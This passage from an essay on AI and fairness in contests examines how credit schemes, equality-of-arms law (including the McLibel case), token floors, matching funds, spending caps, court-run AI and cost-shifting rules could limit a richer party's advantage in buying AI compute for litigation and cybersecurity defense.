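Another option is to let people bid with credits that have no cash value. Ivan Sutherland described an early version in *A Futures Market in Computer Time* (1968). Users of a shared computer at Harvard bid for time in an artificial currency called yen, and people with more important projects got more of it. The auction still put the machine to use when people most wanted it, but personal wealth gave no one an advantage.

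Lin, Fikioris and colleagues show in *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies* that credits can protect people even from rivals who want to shut them out. They study a resource that only one user can have at a time, such as a telescope shared by several laboratories. Suppose ten laboratories share a telescope for 1,000 nights. Each starts with 100 credits, and its fair share is 100 nights.

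Each night, any laboratory with credits left can ask for the telescope, and a random draw picks one of those that asked. The winner pays about 1.3 credits if nobody else asked, 1.8 if one other laboratory did, and 2.4 if all ten did. A simple strategy is for a laboratory to ask only on the best tenth of nights for its work.

Lin and colleagues proved that a laboratory following this strategy gets at least about 62.5% of the value of its 100 best nights, even if the other nine conspire against it. The conspirators can ask for every night, but they pay more when many ask at once and soon run out of credits. No scheme can guarantee more than about 63%, even if everyone cooperates, because several laboratories often want the same night.

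A landlord using such a scheme couldn't buy up the compute that a tenant needs. But without money, nobody can say whether one laboratory's best night is worth more than another's, so the scheme gives each laboratory a share that is fair by that laboratory's own standards and doesn't try to maximize total value. A researcher close to a cure would get as many credits as someone who wants to make a film, unless an official decided otherwise, and officials can play favorites.

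The guarantee also depends on users' needs rising and falling many times, so that a user who loses an auction one night can win another. Most tenants face eviction once, if ever, and need all their compute in the few weeks before a hearing. They would have to save credits for years or borrow future credits, and the model allows neither. Credits suit a firm with a steady stream of small disputes much better.

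## Rules that limit what money can buy in a contest

Auctions and credits affect who gets compute before a contest starts. Governments and courts can instead change the contest itself by helping the weaker side, restraining the stronger one or reducing the advantage of spending more. In Europe, human rights law already limits how unequal two litigants may be.

### Equality of arms

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone the right to a fair hearing. That right includes "equality of arms", the principle that each side must have a reasonable chance to present its case without a substantial disadvantage against its opponent. The European Court of Human Rights faced one of the hardest tests of this principle in *Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom* (2005), which the press called the McLibel case.

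In the 1980s a small London group handed out a leaflet accusing McDonald's of selling unhealthy food, exploiting children and mistreating animals. McDonald's sued Helen Steel and David Morris for libel in 1990. Steel sometimes worked in a bar for about £65 a week, and Morris was an unemployed single parent. Legal aid didn't cover libel, so they defended themselves, with occasional help from volunteer lawyers and about £40,000 in donations. The British government later put McDonald's legal spending at over £10 million, roughly 250 times the amount donated to Steel and Morris.

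McDonald's sued two people over a leaflet, and English law required them to prove that its claims were true. The trial was the longest in English history, with 313 court days, 130 witnesses and 40,000 pages of documents. Daily transcripts cost £750. McDonald's gave the defendants free copies until July 1995, but stopped when they refused to promise not to publicize what people had said in court. The defendants then bought cheaper copies that arrived three weeks late. They still proved several claims, including that McDonald's advertising exploited children. After an appeal, one owed £36,000 in damages and the other £40,000, which McDonald's had not tried to collect by 2005.

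The European Court found that Britain had denied the two defendants a fair trial. It considered what they stood to lose, how complex the case was and how well they could represent themselves. It concluded that patient judges and the "sporadic help" of volunteers could not replace an experienced lawyer who knew the case. Britain had to pay them €35,000 in compensation and €47,311 toward their costs, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. By then Parliament had allowed legal aid in exceptional libel cases.

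But the Court did not require states to spend public money to secure "total equality of arms". A state can meet its duty in other ways, such as by simplifying procedure, and it may refuse legal aid to people who can afford a lawyer or are unlikely to win. In 2002 the Court had rejected a similar complaint from an experienced journalist who had to prove one main allegation in a trial of just over two weeks.

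Under this standard, a landlord could probably use thirty times as many tokens as a tenant, as long as the tenant's AI could find the right defense and present it properly. A very large case might be different, because one of the Court's reasons was the size of the gap between McDonald's and the two defendants.

AI would have removed some of Steel and Morris's handicaps. The documents and the 20,000 pages of transcript come to about 30 million tokens at 500 tokens a page. Claude Sonnet 5.5 could read them all once for $60 at list price, and reading them on Muse would use no more than a third of a week's free allowance. But Steel and Morris would still have had to pay the witnesses' travel costs and question McDonald's experts in court themselves.

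Free AI could also make it easier for governments to refuse legal aid. Britain argued that Steel and Morris had shown they could manage without it, and a future government could argue the same of any defendant with a chatbot. A free account that reaches its usage limit halfway through the evidence resembles the volunteers' sporadic help, but an agent that follows a case from beginning to end might satisfy the Court, even if the opponent had a thousand such agents.

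The Council of Europe's *Relevant human rights and principles* warns that differences in money or digital skill could undermine equality of arms in civil cases. It also describes an Icelandic criminal case, *Sigurður Einarsson*, in which prosecutors used software to search a huge collection of files and the defendants complained that they couldn't search all of it. The European Court found no violation, in part because the prosecutors didn't know everything in the collection either and the defendants had never asked a judge for access. Litigants who think an opponent's AI gives it an unfair advantage should therefore ask for access during the trial.

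### The same dispute under different rules

The table applies several remedies to the earlier $100,000 dispute, in which r = 1, the poorer side has $1,000 worth of tokens and the richer side can spend as much as it likes. The last column gives the value of the AI work from both sides that the judge has to deal with.

| Rule | Poorer side's chance | Richer side spends | Public pays | Work from both sides |
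|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $9,000 | Nothing | $10,000 |
| A $5,000 token grant to the poorer side | 24.5% | $18,500 | $5,000 | $24,500 |
| A public fund matches any lead the richer side takes | 50% | $1,000 | Nothing | $2,000 |
| A cap of $3,000 on each side | 25% | $3,000 | Nothing | $4,000 |
| Decisiveness (r) falls to 0.25 | 39% | $5,950 | Nothing | $6,950 |

Of these rules, only the grant gives the judge more to read, because it makes the contest closer and the richer side responds by spending more. The figures don't include the cost of enforcing each rule, which is highest for matching and caps.

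### Raising the weaker side

Frazier wants Congress to guarantee every American a minimum amount of AI use, which he calls a token floor. The Treasury would buy tokens in bulk through an AI Access Fund, and people could spend their monthly allocation with any certified provider. The money could come from a charge on the revenue of large AI companies or from the existing fund that subsidizes broadband. Frazier prefers a token floor to Sam Altman's universal basic compute because it doesn't tie people to one company, and to Zuckerberg's auction because it guarantees everyone some AI use.

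He doesn't say how large the allocation should be. At $10 a month for each of about 340 million Americans, it would cost $41 billion a year, about fifteen times the $2.7 billion the United States spends on civil legal aid. Under the earlier formula, a year's allocation of $120 would give its owner a 35% chance of winning a $1,000 dispute but less than a 4% chance of winning a $100,000 one.

A token floor is an expensive way to make lawsuits fairer, since most of the people it covers aren't in a lawsuit. But Frazier also wants people to use their tokens for business planning and translation, where they gain without taking from anyone. Someone who would otherwise lose a lawsuit by default may need only a few dollars' worth of tokens to respond in time.

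South Korea plans something similar, a free chatbot with no usage limits, due to open to the whole population in December 2026 (Kim, 2026, *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*). The government requires half of the models to be Korean and plans to run the program through 2030 (Stan, 2026, *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*). It also wants an agent that helps people use public services. Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, reports doubts about what the tokens will cost and how efficient the models are. An allowance with no limit can't lose value when token prices fall, but a litigant who pays for a stronger model will still have an advantage.

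Goodman would give compute to institutions rather than individuals by requiring companies that build data centers to set aside "civic compute credits" for nonprofits, local governments and schools, much as American cable companies had to reserve channels for public use. A legal aid office could use its credits to build one good tool for eviction cases and run it for thousands of tenants, which would give the tenants some of the advantages of a repeat player. The shortage of legal aid lawyers may matter more than a shortage of compute, but credits would still help if AI took over enough of the drafting. Existing public compute programs, such as Empire AI in New York, mostly serve researchers, so they offer little evidence about contests.

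Extra tokens help a litigant only if the AI is allowed to give legal advice. Curl and colleagues describe how Upsolve, a nonprofit, trained volunteers to help people answer debt collection suits in New York. More than 70% of defendants in such suits lose because they never respond. The state's response form has boxes to check, but one asks whether the defendant wants to invoke "laches", a doctrine about unreasonable delay. Upsolve feared its help would break the rules against practicing law without a license. It won a court order protecting the program, but an appeals court overturned it. An AI company offering the same help could face the same legal risk.

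Utah and Arizona have relaxed such rules. Utah lets companies apply for exemptions from its limits on who may practice law or own a law firm, and Arizona dropped its ownership limits. Utah's regulator received only twenty complaints in total, but lawyers and business groups asked both states' supreme courts to restrict the programs. Arizona's court refused, and the number of approved firms there grew from 19 in 2022 to 136 in 2025. Utah's court raised its requirements, and the number there fell from 39 to 11. These figures show little harm to customers, but they don't measure whether customers won more cases.

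### Matching the opponent

Matching does best in the table because the richer side gains nothing by spending more than $1,000. If it spent more, the fund would give its opponent a dollar's worth of tokens for each extra dollar, and the odds would stay even. The fund needs enough money to make this threat credible, but it pays out nothing if the richer side stops at $1,000.

Matching also avoids the main problem with aid scaled to the stake. To give the poorer side tokens worth a quarter of the stake, a court would need to know what winning is worth to the richer side, and a company won't admit that a $10,000 dispute matters to it as much as a $90,000 one. With matching, the court only needs to see what the company spends.

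These savings mean the judge learns less about the case. A hospital that could disprove a false claim with $9,000 of analysis would have a reason to stop at $1,000. The fund could limit this harm by refusing to support claims with little chance of success, as the European Court allows legal aid schemes to do, and by letting a judge exempt work the case needs. A rich litigant could also hide some of its spending so that the fund wouldn't match it.

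Arizona once had a similar rule for elections, which gave publicly funded candidates extra money when privately funded opponents outspent them. The US Supreme Court struck it down in 2011 because it burdened those opponents' political speech. A company sued by its customer would probably make a similar argument about its right to defend itself.

### Capping the stronger side

A cap on each side's spending costs the public little, but it can raise the total spent, as a moderate cap did in the earlier example from Che and Gale. Only a tighter cap both evened the odds and reduced the total. A looser cap, between half of the smaller stake and all of it, changes neither.

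Che and Gale also object that a cap makes the side with less at stake win more often. But they make an exception for large groups such as consumers, which tend to spend too little because each member hopes the others will pay. In that case, a cap helps the group that would gain more in total.

American law has limited contributions to political campaigns since the 1970s, but inflation-adjusted spending on congressional races doubled between 1976 and 1992. Che and Gale point out that other things changed too, and that donors found ways around the limits. The limits may also have brought in new donors. Drazen, Lamo and Stratmann argue in *Political Contribution Caps and Lobby Formation* that a moderate cap strengthens a lobby's bargaining position with politicians, so more lobbies form and total contributions can rise. A cap on litigation spending might similarly encourage more people to sue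 rich companies. Some would have good claims, but the courts would have more cases to hear.

The evidence against spending caps is weaker than it looks. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* (Matějka, Onderstal and de Waegenaere, 2002) found that a cap can raise spending in a particular contest, but that a lower cap always reduces expected spending when the government must set it before anyone knows the stakes. Courts that set one cap for a whole class of disputes would be in that position.

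Pastine studied lobbying of a politician who cares about policy as well as contributions, and who is therefore closer to a judge with a view of the merits. When fines for exceeding a contribution cap are too small to stop all contributions, money has the least influence with a tight cap above zero and the most with no cap.

Courts would struggle to enforce a cap on AI use. A company can run an open-weight model on its own computers, do the research before anyone files a suit, or build a system for a hundred cases without assigning its cost to any of them. Even if courts caught and fined violators, a cap might have no effect. Todd Kaplan and David Wettstein showed that if both sides can exceed a cap at an extra cost, it works like a price rise for both and doesn't change what each side spends or its chance of winning. Che and Gale acknowledged this in a 2006 reply.

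A court can more easily limit what it sees, such as pages, motions, witnesses and demands for documents. These limits don't stop a rich litigant from buying more AI, but they give the litigant fewer places to use the results.

### Making effort count for less

American courts often set page limits on each filing. A party can get around them by filing more often, as the 28 applications before the McLibel trial show, so a court also needs to limit the number of filings. These limits protect the judge from too much reading, whatever AI costs. Their effect on each side's chance of winning is less certain, because a rich litigant can still pay for more drafts to choose from.

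The main risk of tight limits is that they can hurt the side with more to prove. A ten-page limit would have made it almost impossible for Steel and Morris to defend a leaflet full of separate claims. Judges could give more pages to whichever side has the burden of proof.

Limits matter most in discovery, which accounts for a third to a half of the cost of lawsuits that use it, according to Curl and colleagues. They cite an estimate by an association of defense lawyers that the parties hand over more than a thousand pages for every page shown at trial. Federal rules already require requests for documents to be proportional to the needs of the case, but Curl and colleagues expect that judges may approve bigger requests as AI makes each document cheaper to produce. A fixed number of free requests would avoid that problem. A party that wanted more could pay its opponent's cost of answering them,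 unless a judge waived the payment because the opponent holds all the evidence, as an employer often does.

Judges can also take more control of expert evidence and discovery. Curl and colleagues recommend using two powers that federal judges already have. A judge can appoint a neutral expert, whom the parties pay for, instead of hearing two experts who each argue for the side that hired them. A judge can also appoint a special master, an outsider who supervises discovery and settles disputes about it. Either would reduce the advantage of spending more. A single expert can be wrong with nobody to point it out, though a poorer party with AI may now be able to question the expert well.

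More active judges need more time. Curl and colleagues cite Arbel's estimate that AI could increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. The federal courts cost $9.4 billion a year. Spending the entire civil legal aid budget on them would add at most 30% to their capacity and would take lawyers away from the weaker side. Curl and colleagues suggest other sources of money, such as taxes on legal services or on investors who fund lawsuits. They consider expanding the courts more realistic than Arbel does.

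A court could also run its own AI and let both sides use it. Lawsuits would resemble a market with batch trading, where a small lead in speed no longer wins. The tool could summarize the record, check citations and list defenses each side might have missed. One early report suggests that AI is helping Brazil's courts resolve cases faster. But a mistake in the court's tool would affect everyone, and a rich litigant could pay someone to find it. The Council of Europe says a fair trial probably requires that the parties can challenge an AI system's errors and biases, so a court would at least have to publish how its tool works.

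Some disputes could go to an AI arbitrator instead of a court. Curl and colleagues support this if both sides freely choose it, for instance when a debtor prefers a quick decision to years of waiting. But companies often force arbitration on customers, who can't negotiate the contracts, and a company that also chose the AI would have more influence over the outcome than it could buy with extra tokens.

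### Who pays the winner's costs

In England and Wales, the loser normally pays the winner's reasonable legal costs. This deters bad claims, such as the AI-written suits that American mortgage companies complain about. Suppose a claim against a company has a 5% chance of winning $10,000 and costs $405 to file. If each side pays its own costs, the claimant can expect to gain only $95 on average. If a losing claimant must also pay the company's $5,000 legal bill, the expected loss is over $4,600.

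The same rule makes evenly matched rivals spend more. The table shows by how much in a $100,000 dispute with r = 0.25.

| Cost rule | Each side spends |
|---|---|
| Each side pays its own costs | $6,250 |
| The loser pays the winner a fixed $5,000 | $6,875 |
| The loser pays all of the winner's costs | $16,700 |

A fixed payment deters most bad claims and adds only 10% to spending, so it seems better than full repayment when AI makes extra work easy to buy.

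Loser-pays rules also deter poorer people with good cases. In England, people on legal aid usually don't have to pay a successful opponent's costs but can recover their own if they win. Steel and Morris had no such protection, and they avoided a claim for costs only because McDonald's chose not to make one. Extending the protection to everyone of modest means would remove the deterrent against their bad claims, unless it applied only after a judge had found that a claim had some merit.

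### Paying for defense in common

Cybersecurity needs different rules, because giving criminals a fair chance is not a goal. Public money spent on repairing shared software would help small firms most, because they can least afford to search for flaws themselves. It would also protect programs whose volunteer maintainers have little reason to pay for defense. If such a program is worth $1 million to an attacker and a break-in would cost its users at least $2 million in total, then by the earlier deterrence calculation a public fund should spend the full $1 million on defending it.

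Governments have begun to buy AI for their own defense. In September 2026 OpenAI agreed with the US General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to drop its usual license fee of $15 per user per month and halve the price of usage. According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, the offer also covers state, local and tribal governments and includes support for the people who defend their networks. A small town would still have to pay half the usual price for usage and find someone to act on the results. The agreement does not help volunteer maintainers, and it is too early to know whether it prevents break-ins.

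The strongest argument against a public fund is that large companies might stop paying for security work they would otherwise do. The fund could avoid this by concentrating on small components that no large company looks after, or by charging the companies that use the shared code.

Governments also have a conflict of interest, because their intelligence agencies use unrepaired flaws to spy. A fund that told those agencies first about the flaws it found would leave everyone exposed for longer, so the law should require the fund to tell the maintainers at once. The fund would also need to help small organizations install repairs quickly, since attackers can learn about a flaw from its published repair.
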